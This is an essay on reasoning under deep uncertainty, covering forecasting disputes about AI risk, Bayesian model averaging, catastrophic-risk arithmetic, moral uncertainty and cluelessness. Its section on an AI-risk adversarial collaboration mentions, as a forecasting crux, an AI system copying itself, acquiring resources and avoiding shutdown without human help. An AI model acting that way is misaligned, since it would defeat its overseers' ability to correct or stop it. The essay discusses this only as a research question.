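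The Simon-Ehrlich bet was a poor test because its result depended on which decade it covered. Ehrlich would have won in most of the 99 ten-year periods in 109 years of price records. According to Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie also found that the winner varied from decade to decade, and that the five metals cost about as much in 2022 as in 1900. Prices can rise in most periods and still change little over the long run if they fall steeply in a few.

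However, Simon's win did not depend on the choice of metals. In *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Kirchner calculates that Simon would also have won a bet on 42 commodities in the 1980s, and again in the following decade.

Suppose, for illustration, that Simon's theory gave a 60 per cent chance that prices would fall over a decade, and Ehrlich's gave a 40 per cent chance. A fall would then be 1.5 times as likely on Simon's theory. Someone who had thought Ehrlich's theory ten times as probable as Simon's should, after one decade of falling prices, think it 6.7 times as probable. Prices would have to fall for twelve decades in a row before that person thought Simon's theory ten times as probable as Ehrlich's.

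Ehrlich could reasonably stay fairly confident after losing the bet. But he had picked the metals and accepted the terms, so he could not reasonably treat the result as meaningless. We do not know whether he would have called the bet meaningless if he had won.

### An organised argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute studied a similar disagreement more carefully. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and generalist forecasters had disagreed widely about the main risks to humanity. The institute followed up with an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 22 people discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. The institute published the findings in March 2024 as *Results from an adversarial collaboration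 on AI risk*.

The concerned participants were specialists. The sceptical ones were mainly *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events over months or a few years. These were the median estimates:

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Both groups moved slightly towards each other, but many participants said that the arguments they had heard were not the reason.

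The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The answer was expected to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point.

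The Forecasting Research Institute doubts that misunderstanding or lack of effort explains the result. Different expectations for the years up to 2030 seem to explain only a little of the gap, while different expectations for later decades seem to explain more. The institute also considers differences in worldview. Sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly and wanted strong evidence before giving it up.

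The groups were much closer on a wider question with a longer deadline. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40 per cent, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within a thousand years. Their dispute was therefore more about how soon and how badly things would go wrong than about whether AI is dangerous at all.

Twenty-two volunteers are a small sample, and the groups differed in profession as well as in opinion. The journal version, Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, is subtitled as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

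In 2025 the institute also checked the 2022 tournament's short-term forecasts against what had happened. Specialists and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and the specialists 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across the tournament, short-term accuracy had little relation to how much long-term risk a forecaster saw, so checking short-term forecasts may not show who is right about 2100.

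### Two readings of AI progress

Two widely read publications of April 2025 disagreed about AI in much the same way. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, and progress then accelerates to superintelligence within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and that its effects will take decades.

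Both groups know the same test results, but each has a reason to discount the evidence the other finds most convincing. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team predicts that AI will begin to improve itself in a self-reinforcing loop within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting systems will make present limits irrelevant. If so, slow adoption by businesses today is weak evidence about what comes later. Narayanan and Kapoor think success on tests is a poor guide to usefulness at work, so they don't infer much about the economy from the lengthening time horizons that METR measures.

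The AI Futures Project calls its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". Narayanan and Kapoor similarly write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to find a middle ground between the two worldviews, and hard to understand one while committed to the other. Averaging the two timelines would give a date that neither worldview supports.

The two sides also favor different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor want to make societies more resilient to accidents and misuse as AI spreads. They warn that restricting access to AI would concentrate power and could make societies more fragile. The AI Futures Project wants more direct control over AI development. Its July 2026 proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies disclose more, and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios'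 *First look* (2026).

Yet members of the two teams found a good deal to agree on. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, they say jointly that:

- AI will be at least as important as the internet;
- most existing tests of AI will probably soon be too easy, though AI may still fail at ordinary tasks;
- nobody has yet solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend;
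- AI should not control critical systems;
- outside audits and more openness from companies would help, and governments need more ability to follow what is happening;
- a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research would be bad, and governments should watch for one.

They also agree that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that AI will be a normal technology until such AI arrives. Their main disagreement is therefore about whether it is coming soon. The answer will eventually become clear, but if such AI doesn't arrive, a 2025 forecast of 2 to 10 years won't be proved wrong until about 2035.

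### Patient reasoning or protection from evidence?

These cases have two possible explanations. Worldviews may be rational *priors* (the credences people hold before new evidence arrives) that the evidence so far has been too weak to shift. Or worldviews may protect beliefs from evidence, because people have social or personal reasons to keep those beliefs.

Failure to agree doesn't by itself show that anyone is being irrational. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The final estimates in the AI study were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent, which are odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832. If both groups see the same evidence and agree on its strength, their estimates change like this:

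| Evidence | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as likely if catastrophe is not coming | 2.4% | 0.012% |
| None | 20% | 0.12% |
| 10 times as likely if catastrophe is coming | 71% | 1.2% |
| 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming | 98% | 19% |
| 10,000 times as likely if catastrophe is coming | over 99.9% | 92% |

Fairly strong evidence of danger would widen the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to about 70, even if everyone reasoned perfectly. Only overwhelming evidence would bring both groups to similarly high estimates. An observer who saw the gap widen might wrongly conclude that one side was refusing to listen.

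Still, the explanations make different predictions. If worldviews are priors, people who agree beforehand on what a result would mean should change their views in the same direction when it arrives, by roughly as much as they said they would. They should also accept tests that might go against them. If worldviews protect beliefs, people will avoid such tests, or find fault with them only after the results go against them. They will also judge identical evidence more harshly when it favours the other side, and their opinions will depend more on their social group than on their information.

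The predictions are less clear when people disagree about what a result means. After a year of strong test scores and slow business adoption, the two AI teams could rationally move further apart, since each has a theory of why one half of the evidence matters more. Such theories may well be true, but unless the teams also say what would count against them, they can use them to excuse failed predictions, as a scientist can always blame the instruments.

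The AI study fits the first explanation better. Its participants looked for tests and said in advance how much the results would change their views, which someone protecting a belief has reason to avoid. But some of them may not follow through when the results come in. Ehrlich's case is harder to judge. He accepted the bet, which suggests he was willing to have his view tested, but dismissing the whole result afterwards looks more like protecting a belief. Cultural theory gives a reason to expect such protection, but the simulations built on it assume that social life and beliefs about nature are linked, so they are not evidence for that link.

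A worldview can shape both a person's empirical estimates and their values. Someone may update sensibly on a disputed number but still refuse to reconsider the values behind their policy, because observations may not settle which values are right, as with the total and average views of population.

How much a regulator should spend on early evidence depends on which explanation is correct. If the two sides in the ageing-drug dispute hold rational priors, a large trial that measures birth rates among people taking the drug could bring them closer before the main decision. If they are protecting their beliefs, the losing side will find fault with the trial once the results are out, so the regulator should get both sides to write down before the trial which results would change their minds, and by how much. This takes little effort under either explanation, but it doesn't address their disagreement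 about birth rates after the trial ends.

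## Can one simply average over the models?

Someone who can't tell which model is right can avoid choosing by giving each model a weight and averaging the forecasts. The standard way to do this is *Bayesian model averaging*. With two models, M1 and M2, the probability of an outcome is

P(outcome) = P(outcome | M1) × P(M1 | data) + P(outcome | M2) × P(M2 | data)

where the upright bar means "given", and longer lists of models add further terms. The weights come from Bayes' rule:

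P(M1 | data) = P(data | M1) × P(M1) / P(data)

P(M1) is the prior credence in the model. P(data | M1) is the likelihood, averaged over all the values the model's parameters might take. This averaging counts against a model flexible enough to fit almost anything. P(data) makes the weights add up to 1.

If two models make the data equally probable, the likelihoods cancel and the weights are just the priors. The exponential and the logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 come close to this. Suppose an observer knows that one of these two exact curves is right. The six measurements over the first five doublings typically favour the true curve, the logistic, by a factor of only about 1.3. The forecast for the twentieth doubling then depends almost entirely on the observer's prior:

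| Prior credence in the exponential | Credence after five doublings | Average forecast for the twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | about 460,000 |
| 10% | 8% | about 85,000 |
| 1% | 0.8% | about 9,000 |

The true value is 999. Even an observer who began 99 per cent confident in the right curve gets an average about nine times too high. If the measurements continue to the eighth doubling, they typically favour the logistic by more than 100,000 to 1, and an observer who started with equal credences gets within 1 per cent of the truth. So averaging works well once the data distinguish between the models, but someone forecasting the year 2300 doesn't have such data.

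Equal priors are not neutral, because they depend on how the forecaster divides up the list of models. If the forecaster adds the logistic with a ceiling of a million and gives each of the three curves a third of the credence, the forecast before any measurements is about 520,000. If the forecaster instead treats the two logistics as versions of one model that share half the credence, it is about 650,000.

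### When the right model is missing

The weights add up to 1 even if every model on the list is wrong. Suppose the list contains only the exponential and the logistic with a ceiling of a million, but the true ceiling is 1,000. At the eighth doubling, both models predict 256 and the true value is 204. Their errors are almost identical, so the weights stay near 50 per cent each, and the average forecast for the twentieth doubling is about 780,000. More data would eventually shift the weight towards whichever of the two wrong models fits better.

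A natural repair is to add an entry for "none of these", but it is hard to say what that entry predicts. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that even a crude answer can matter a great deal. When a report calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

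P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if the argument is flawed. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, almost entirely because the argument might be flawed.

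The chance that the report is flawed is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. The background theory can be wrong too. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it.

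Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the planet. A safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, used an argument with about 30 steps to put one such risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent. The argument did have a flaw, because it treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit was below one in a trillion per year, so correcting the flaw did not reveal a danger.

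*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. Under the formula, the exact size of such a number hardly matters. Suppose the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed must then be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had given a good reason for a figure that low.

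One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. This holds for a calculated risk of 40 per cent, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Another objection is that the method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it is harmless. Ord and his colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90 per cent chance that their method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

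The weak point is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is unsound, which is close to a guess. Someone who thinks a collider would be just as safe if the safety report contained a mistake can put it at one in a billion, and the correction for possible mistakes disappears. Independent arguments are more useful than a better guess, because a disaster would then require all of them to fail. The safety case for the Geneva collider has this form. Standard physics implies that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge and be no more dangerous than those that cosmic rays would already have made. If that is wrong too, the survival of dense stars limits how fast such a black hole could grow.

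### The model with the most at stake

Averaging payoffs also means that an unlikely model can dominate the result if it predicts a large enough payoff. Suppose we give 1 per cent credence to a model that predicts an action will do 1,000,000 units of good, and 99 per cent to a model that predicts 100 units. The first contributes 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 to the expected value, and the second contributes 0.99 × 100 = 99. The first model therefore accounts for about 99 per cent of the total. Our credence in it would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 before the two contributed equally.

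It is not strange in itself for an unlikely model to have a large effect on the average. People insure their houses because a fire, though unlikely, would be very costly. But over long periods the gap between the models' forecasts can grow without limit, while the credences stay the same because no new data separate the models. An exponential model with a credence of 1 per cent already accounted for about nine-tenths of the average forecast for the twentieth doubling.

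### An infinite expected loss

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, found an extreme form of this problem, now known as the dismal theorem. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases from a limited number of observations.
2. These leave them unsure how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a distribution with *fat tails*, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.
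3. In many economic models, the loss of wellbeing grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.
4. If the loss grows fast enough compared with the fall in probability, the expected benefit of having one more unit of consumption in the future is infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot give an answer.

Weitzman also made rough estimates for the climate. From 22 published studies he took a 5 per cent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause at least 7°C of warming, and a 1 per cent chance of at least 10°C. He then allowed for the further greenhouse gases that warming releases from thawing soils. In the usual formula, warming is 1.2 / (1 − g), where g measures how strongly the climate amplifies its own warming. Warming of 10°C corresponds to a g of 0.88. The extra gases add an estimated 0.067 to g, which raises the warming to 22.6°C. For his main example he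 rounded the results to a 5 per cent chance of at least 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of at least 20°C.

He called these figures "wildly uncertain", and they now look too high, because the IPCC's 2021 range of 2 to 5°C implies that 7°C is much less likely. His theoretical point doesn't depend on them. Experience provides little evidence about the probability of events far outside it, so any estimate of that probability depends mostly on the prior.

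Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied with a simpler version that makes the conditions clear. Let c be future consumption as a share of today's. Suppose wellbeing is proportional to −c^(1 − α), where a larger α means a stronger dislike of risk, and the probability density near zero is proportional to c^k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected loss is finite only if α is less than k + 2. The table applies two of his examples to successively worse disasters, and sets the contribution of the mildest band to 1:

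| Consumption left | α = 2.5, k = 1.5 | α = 3.5, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.001 | 32 |

In the first example, an analyst can stop adding after a row or two and miss almost none of the total. In the second, each band is worse and less likely than the one before but adds more to the total, which therefore grows without limit. Both distributions have fat tails, so fat tails alone do not produce the theorem's result.

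Nordhaus thinks the second case is unrealistic because it implies that people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a hit, even one in 10^1,000,000. He would treat the end of all consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He also argues that the record of past climates puts an upper limit on how sensitive the climate can be, and that the distribution of past economic disasters doesn't have a fat enough tail. Finally, the theorem does not include policies. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect which policy we choose.

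Weitzman responded to an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Weitzman (2011) described himself as far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details, and those ideas seem the right thing to defend. Nordhaus has a good case against the infinity, but the 2009 paper had already proposed to remove it by putting a finite value on avoiding the end of civilisation. The answer then depends on that value. In the second example, suppose the worst possible disaster leaves 0.01 per cent of today's consumption instead of 1 per cent. The expected loss is then about eleven times as large, and nobody has the data to choose between the two figures.

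### Settling the stars

Tiny credences can also dominate when every payoff is finite. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is a public health programme that would give people 10,000 extra years of healthy life, which he uses as his unit of value. The other is research to reduce the risk of human extinction. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on reducing this risk for a thousand years, it could raise the chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so the research raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10^-14.

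In his *steady-state* model, people stay on Earth and produce 6 billion healthy years of life every year, which is 600,000 units. The value of the research is roughly

(2 × 10^-14) × 600,000 / r

where r is the yearly rate of events that cancel the difference it made. A later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or another civilisation might have replaced ours if we had died out. The research beats the health programme only if r is below about 1 in 80 million a year.

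In his *cubic-growth* model, people spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people on average. The number of stars they can reach grows with the cube of the time elapsed, apart from a slowdown once they have filled the Milky Way. Cutting r to a tenth can therefore multiply the value by as much as 10,000. This table gives the value of the research, with the health programme set to 1:

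| r, per year | Steady state | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |

Suppose someone averages over the two models, with a credence of 99.9 per cent in the steady state, where r is 1 in 1,000, and 0.1 per cent in cubic growth. In the steady state, the research is nearly worthless. If cubic growth is right, they think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is as low as one in a million. The probability that both hold is one in a million, and the research would then be worth 47 million times as much as the health programme. On average, the research therefore comes out 47 times as good as the health programme.

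Adding a one-in-a-million chance that computers around each star could support 10^25 happy lives makes the spending about 158 billion times as good. Nearly all of that value depends on a combination of assumptions that has a probability of 10^-12, and also on the money making a difference to survival, which has a probability of 2 × 10^-14.

Tarsney concludes that the case for the research is strong for anyone who simply maximises expected value, but may rest on "minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs". But he chose cautious numbers. If instead $1 million reduces the risk by one in ten billion, and the future solar system holds a hundred times as much value as today's Earth, the research has the higher expected value in the steady-state model whenever r is below 0.6 per cent a year. People who find those numbers reasonable can favour the research without relying on the possibility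 of settling other stars, though they still rely on a small chance that their money makes the difference.

### Averaging over moral theories

People who are unsure which moral theory is right could also average over the theories. They would multiply the value that each theory gives an option by their credence in the theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest *expected moral value*. If they instead followed only the most plausible of many theories, and their credence in it was 10 per cent, they might choose an option that they are 90 per cent sure is much worse.

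Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, worked out what averaging recommends when an action affects how many people will exist. They found that as the number of people grows, the total view outweighs most of its rivals, however little credence we give it.

For example, suppose a person with a welfare of 20 joins a population of N people whose average welfare is 80. The total rises by 20 whatever the size of N, but the average falls by 60 / (N + 1), which shrinks towards zero as N grows. If someone has equal credence in the total and average views and counts one point of average welfare as equal to a billion points of total welfare, the total view still determines the verdict once there are more than 3 billion people.

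Greaves and Ord also give a more practical example, in which the present generation gives up 0.1 per cent of its welfare to cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. They suppose that humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 7 billion new people per century:

- The cost is 0.001 × 7 billion, which equals 7 million lives.
- The expected gain is 70 trillion future lives divided by 100,000, which is 700 million lives.

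On the total view, the net benefit is 99 times as large as the sacrifice. A person-affecting view that counts only people alive today includes the sacrifice but almost none of the benefit. Someone who averages over the two views, with 98 per cent credence in the person-affecting view and 2 per cent in the total view, should therefore make the sacrifice. In a similar example about settling 100,000 planets, a credence of about one in 100 million in the total view is enough.

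Strictly, the view that comes to dominate the average is a mixture of the total view and any critical-level views that the person finds credible. With 40 per cent credence in the total view and 10 per cent in a view with a critical level of c, the mixture has a critical level of c/5. If welfare in future lives were below that level, averaging would recommend preventing those lives instead.

All these calculations need an exchange rate between theories. Greaves and Ord illustrate the difficulty with two populations:

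| | People | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| B | 16 | 25 | 400 |

If we give the two views equal credence, B seems to win, because it gains 200 on one view and loses only 25 on the other. But we can multiply all the average view's values by a million without changing how it ranks populations, and then A wins easily.

One response is to look for cases where the theories agree and match their scales there. This works well for the total and person-affecting views, which agree about the value of helping someone who already exists. It works less well for the total and average views. They agree about the value of raising everyone's welfare in a population of fixed size, but the exchange rate between their scales depends on that size. If we match them at 4 people, B wins, and if we match them at 16, A wins.

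Another response gives every theory's values the same spread across some set of options, so that no theory has more influence just because its numbers are larger. It is then much harder for one theory to dominate, and Greaves and Ord leave open whether this would happen in realistic cases. But someone has to choose the set of options, and the answer can depend on that choice. A third response is that moral theories have a built-in scale, so an average view with its values multiplied by a million is a separate theory with its own credence. This makes the calculation possible, but people then have to decide how much credence to give each version, with nothing to check their answer against.

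### Should we accept such results?

Philosophers call a decision theory *fanatical* if it recommends giving up any certain finite gain for any chance, however small, of a large enough gain. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, gives an example adapted from Hayden Wilkinson. A donor can save 1,000 lives for certain, or fund research that has a 1 in 10^18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, so expected value theory recommends it, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

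Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022. He distrusts our intuitions about such cases because people reason badly about small probabilities, and he argues that the alternatives are worse. One of the main arguments proceeds by small steps:

1. A 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000 lives is better than saving 1,000 for certain.
2. In general, it is worth accepting a probability 1 per cent lower if the payoff becomes ten times as large, or larger still if necessary.
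3. After about 4,100 such trades, the probability is around 1 in 10^18.
4. If every option is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.

To resist this conclusion, a moderate has to reject one of the trades or deny that "better than" carries over from step to step. Rejecting a trade means holding that, at some point, no increase in the payoff could make up for a 1 per cent fall in its probability. That is hard to believe of any particular step, but the conclusion is also hard to believe.

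Barrett replies that some of the arguments for fanaticism defeat only certain kinds of moderation, and that the others raise problems which fanatics also face. He adds that fanaticism has absurd consequences of its own. Given some widely accepted assumptions, any chance of an infinitely good outcome beats every finite one, so fanatics should spend their lives pursuing such chances. Moderates still need a rule to replace expected value, and the candidates handle the difficult cases differently:

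- *Bounded utility* puts a limit on how much good outcomes can count. But if the world already contains enough value to be near the limit, the rule can prefer saving 1,000 lives to a 90 per cent chance of 10^27.
- *Tail discounting* ignores the best and worst outcomes when their probability is below some threshold. It rejects the long-shot research, unless there is already a 1 per cent chance that 10^27 lives will exist anyway. The outcome is then too likely to ignore, and the research wins again.
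- *Difference-making discounting* ignores tiny probabilities that the choice itself makes an enormous difference. Barrett finds this version the most attractive, though he doesn't commit himself to it.

The last rule works poorly for shared projects. With a threshold of one in a billion, a donor would ignore the 2 × 10^-14 chance that Tarsney's $1 million prevents extinction. If every donor did the same, nobody would contribute to the thousand-year effort behind that figure, which amounts to 500 billion such grants and would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point.

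Greaves and Ord suggest asking whether a case is more like buying insurance or more like *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom's story of a stranger who promises any reward you name in return for your wallet. They think their extinction example is more like insurance, because an honest inquirer should have at least about 1 per cent credence in the total view. By contrast, they think a minute credence that setting cats on fire is good should not affect anyone's behaviour. They accept, though, that a reader could reasonably take their results as evidence against averaging over moral theories at all.

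The comparison with insurance distinguishes the stronger examples from the weaker ones fairly well. A 2 per cent credence in a view with 99 times as much at stake is a good reason to make a small sacrifice, if the exchange rate between the views is defensible. Tarsney's figure of 158 billion is much less persuasive, because it comes from multiplying several tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate to within a factor of a thousand.

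The flawed-argument formula makes such figures harder to trust, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind a probability of 2 × 10^-14 is far larger than the probability itself. A mistake could hardly make the collider's risk lower, but it could reverse the sign of the research grant's effect, since work on dangerous pathogens might start a pandemic through a laboratory accident instead of preventing one. If the grant lowers the chance of survival by 2 × 10^-14 instead of raising it, the enormous expected gain becomes an equally large expected loss, and no study could detect the difference.

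## What can be decided without precise probabilities?

Averaging over models requires a probability for each one, and in many of the cases discussed so far the result depended on a probability that nobody could justify. Decision theorists have therefore looked for rules that work with a range of probabilities, or with none.

Suppose a government must choose one of three strategies before it knows whether the coming century will bring slow or fast change. Strategy A suits slow change, B suits fast change, and C is a compromise. The numbers measure how good the results would be:

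| Strategy | Slow change | Fast change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 90 |
| C | 70 | 60 |

With a precise credence p in fast change, the expected values are 100 − 100p for A, 20 + 70p for B and 70 − 10p for C. A is best if p is below 1/3, C if p is between 1/3 and 0.625, and B if p is above 0.625. The usual objection to expected value is that the evidence may not support any single p. A government that knows only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6 should still choose C. But if p could be anything from 0.2 to 0.7, each strategy is best for some values of p, and the government needs another rule to choose between them.

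### Judging options by their worst results

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst results here are 0 for A, 20 for B and 60 for C, so maximin selects C. The standard objection is that this is too pessimistic. Maximin would select C even if A yielded a million under slow change and nearly all the evidence pointed to slow change.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a version that takes some account of the evidence. The decision-maker finds each option's lowest expected value across the range of probabilities, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. With p between 0.2 and 0.7, the lowest expected values are 30 for A, 34 for B and 63 for C, so C wins again. If A yielded a million under slow change, A would win.

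Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, objects that people who follow this rule must still act as if the worst estimate for each option were correct. He also cites a result by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele that the rule can require people to pay to avoid free information. For example, suppose someone can pay 40 for a bet that returns 100 if a fair coin, already tossed but still covered, shows heads. The expected gain is 10, so they accept. Now suppose a friend offers to tell them first whether the coin "matches" the century, meaning heads with fast change or tails with slow. If it matches, their credence in heads becomes the same as their credence in fast change, 0.2 to 0.7, and the lowest expected result of the bet is a loss of 20. If it doesn't, their credence in heads becomes 0.3 to 0.8, and the lowest expected result is a loss of 10. They would turn the bet down in either case.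 Seeing this in advance, they would pay up to 10 to stop the friend from telling them.

*Minimax regret* compares each option with what else the decision-maker could have done. *Regret* is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances:

| Strategy | Regret if change is slow | Regret if change is fast | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
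| A | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is C. Cai considers it less conservative than maximin, which he thinks often leads to overcautious decisions. A disaster that no option can prevent adds nothing to any option's regret, so it doesn't affect the choice. Economists have used the rule for investment in agricultural research, and for climate policy when they did not know how sensitive the climate is or how much damage warming does.

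Its main weakness is that adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose someone proposes strategy D, which would yield 170 under slow change and lose 50 under fast change. The best possible result under slow change is now 170 instead of 100, so the other strategies all have 70 more regret in that case:

| Strategy | Maximum regret without D | Maximum regret with D |
|---|---|---|
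| A | 90 | 90 |
| B | 80 | 150 |
| C | 30 | 100 |
| D | – | 140 |

The government should now choose A instead of C, although neither has changed and it does not choose D. A defender can say that D is a real opportunity and that missing it is a loss. This is consistent, but it means that whoever draws up the list of options can influence the result. For plans that cover centuries, no list is likely to be complete.

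### Requiring every probability to agree

Maximin and minimax regret always produce an answer. A more cautious approach leaves options unranked when the evidence doesn't settle which is better. Under what Mogensen calls the maximality rule, or the *unanimity rule*, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability assignment that the evidence leaves open. An option is permissible unless another option is better in this sense.

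With p between 0.2 and 0.7, the rule doesn't rank any pair of strategies, because the order of each pair reverses within that range. A and C switch at 1/3, A and B at about 0.47, and B and C at 0.625. All three strategies are therefore permissible. With a narrower range of 0.4 to 0.6, C would beat both others.

Unranked options are not equally good. If A and C were exactly equal, giving A one extra point in both futures would make A better than C. But with that extra point, their ranking would switch at a probability of about 0.34, which is still well inside the range, so they would remain unranked.

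Many people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. The unanimity rule permits this pair of choices, which is an advantage only if the choices are reasonable.

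Mogensen discusses two main objections to the rule. One is that the rule can permit an option that is never the best. For example, C could be replaced with a strategy that yields 55 under slow change and 45 under fast change. For every value of p, either A or B does better than this strategy, but neither does better across the whole range, so the rule permits it.

The other objection, from Adam Elga, involves two bets offered one after the other. One pays $15 if change is slow and loses $10 if it is fast. The other pays $15 if change is fast and loses $10 if it is slow. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Yet with p between 0.2 and 0.7, each bet has a negative expected value for some admissible value of p, so the rule permits people to refuse both. Its defenders have to say that a series of choices can be irrational even if each choice is permissible.

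Mogensen concludes that we can't rule out the unanimity rule, and that its rivals all have serious faults too. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines another alternative, robust satisficing, which favours options that do well enough across many scenarios.

### Cluelessness

The unanimity rule would matter little if it were silent only in made-up examples. But an older argument suggests that we know very little about the total effects of almost anything we do. James Lenman published it in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of our actions make them right or wrong. In outline, following MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, it runs:

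1. Actions that affect which people will exist usually have massive effects that nobody can foresee.
2. Many of the most important actions are of this kind, and a great many trivial ones help to bring such actions about.
3. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a drop in the ocean.
4. So if only consequences matter, we have almost no idea what we ought to do.

Mogensen retells the story of Johann Kühberger, who said that as a boy he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Far less dramatic acts also have large effects. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which is enough to change which children some of them conceive, and those children go on to affect others. These effects don't fade over time, and we shouldn't expect the good and bad ones to cancel out. If 10,000 independent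 effects each add or subtract one point at random, the total is on average about 80 points from zero.

Greaves therefore accepts that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one action will turn out better than another. But she denies that this matters for expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Greaves calls such cases *simple*. If we give both stories the same credence, their effects on expected value cancel exactly, leaving only the foreseeable benefit.

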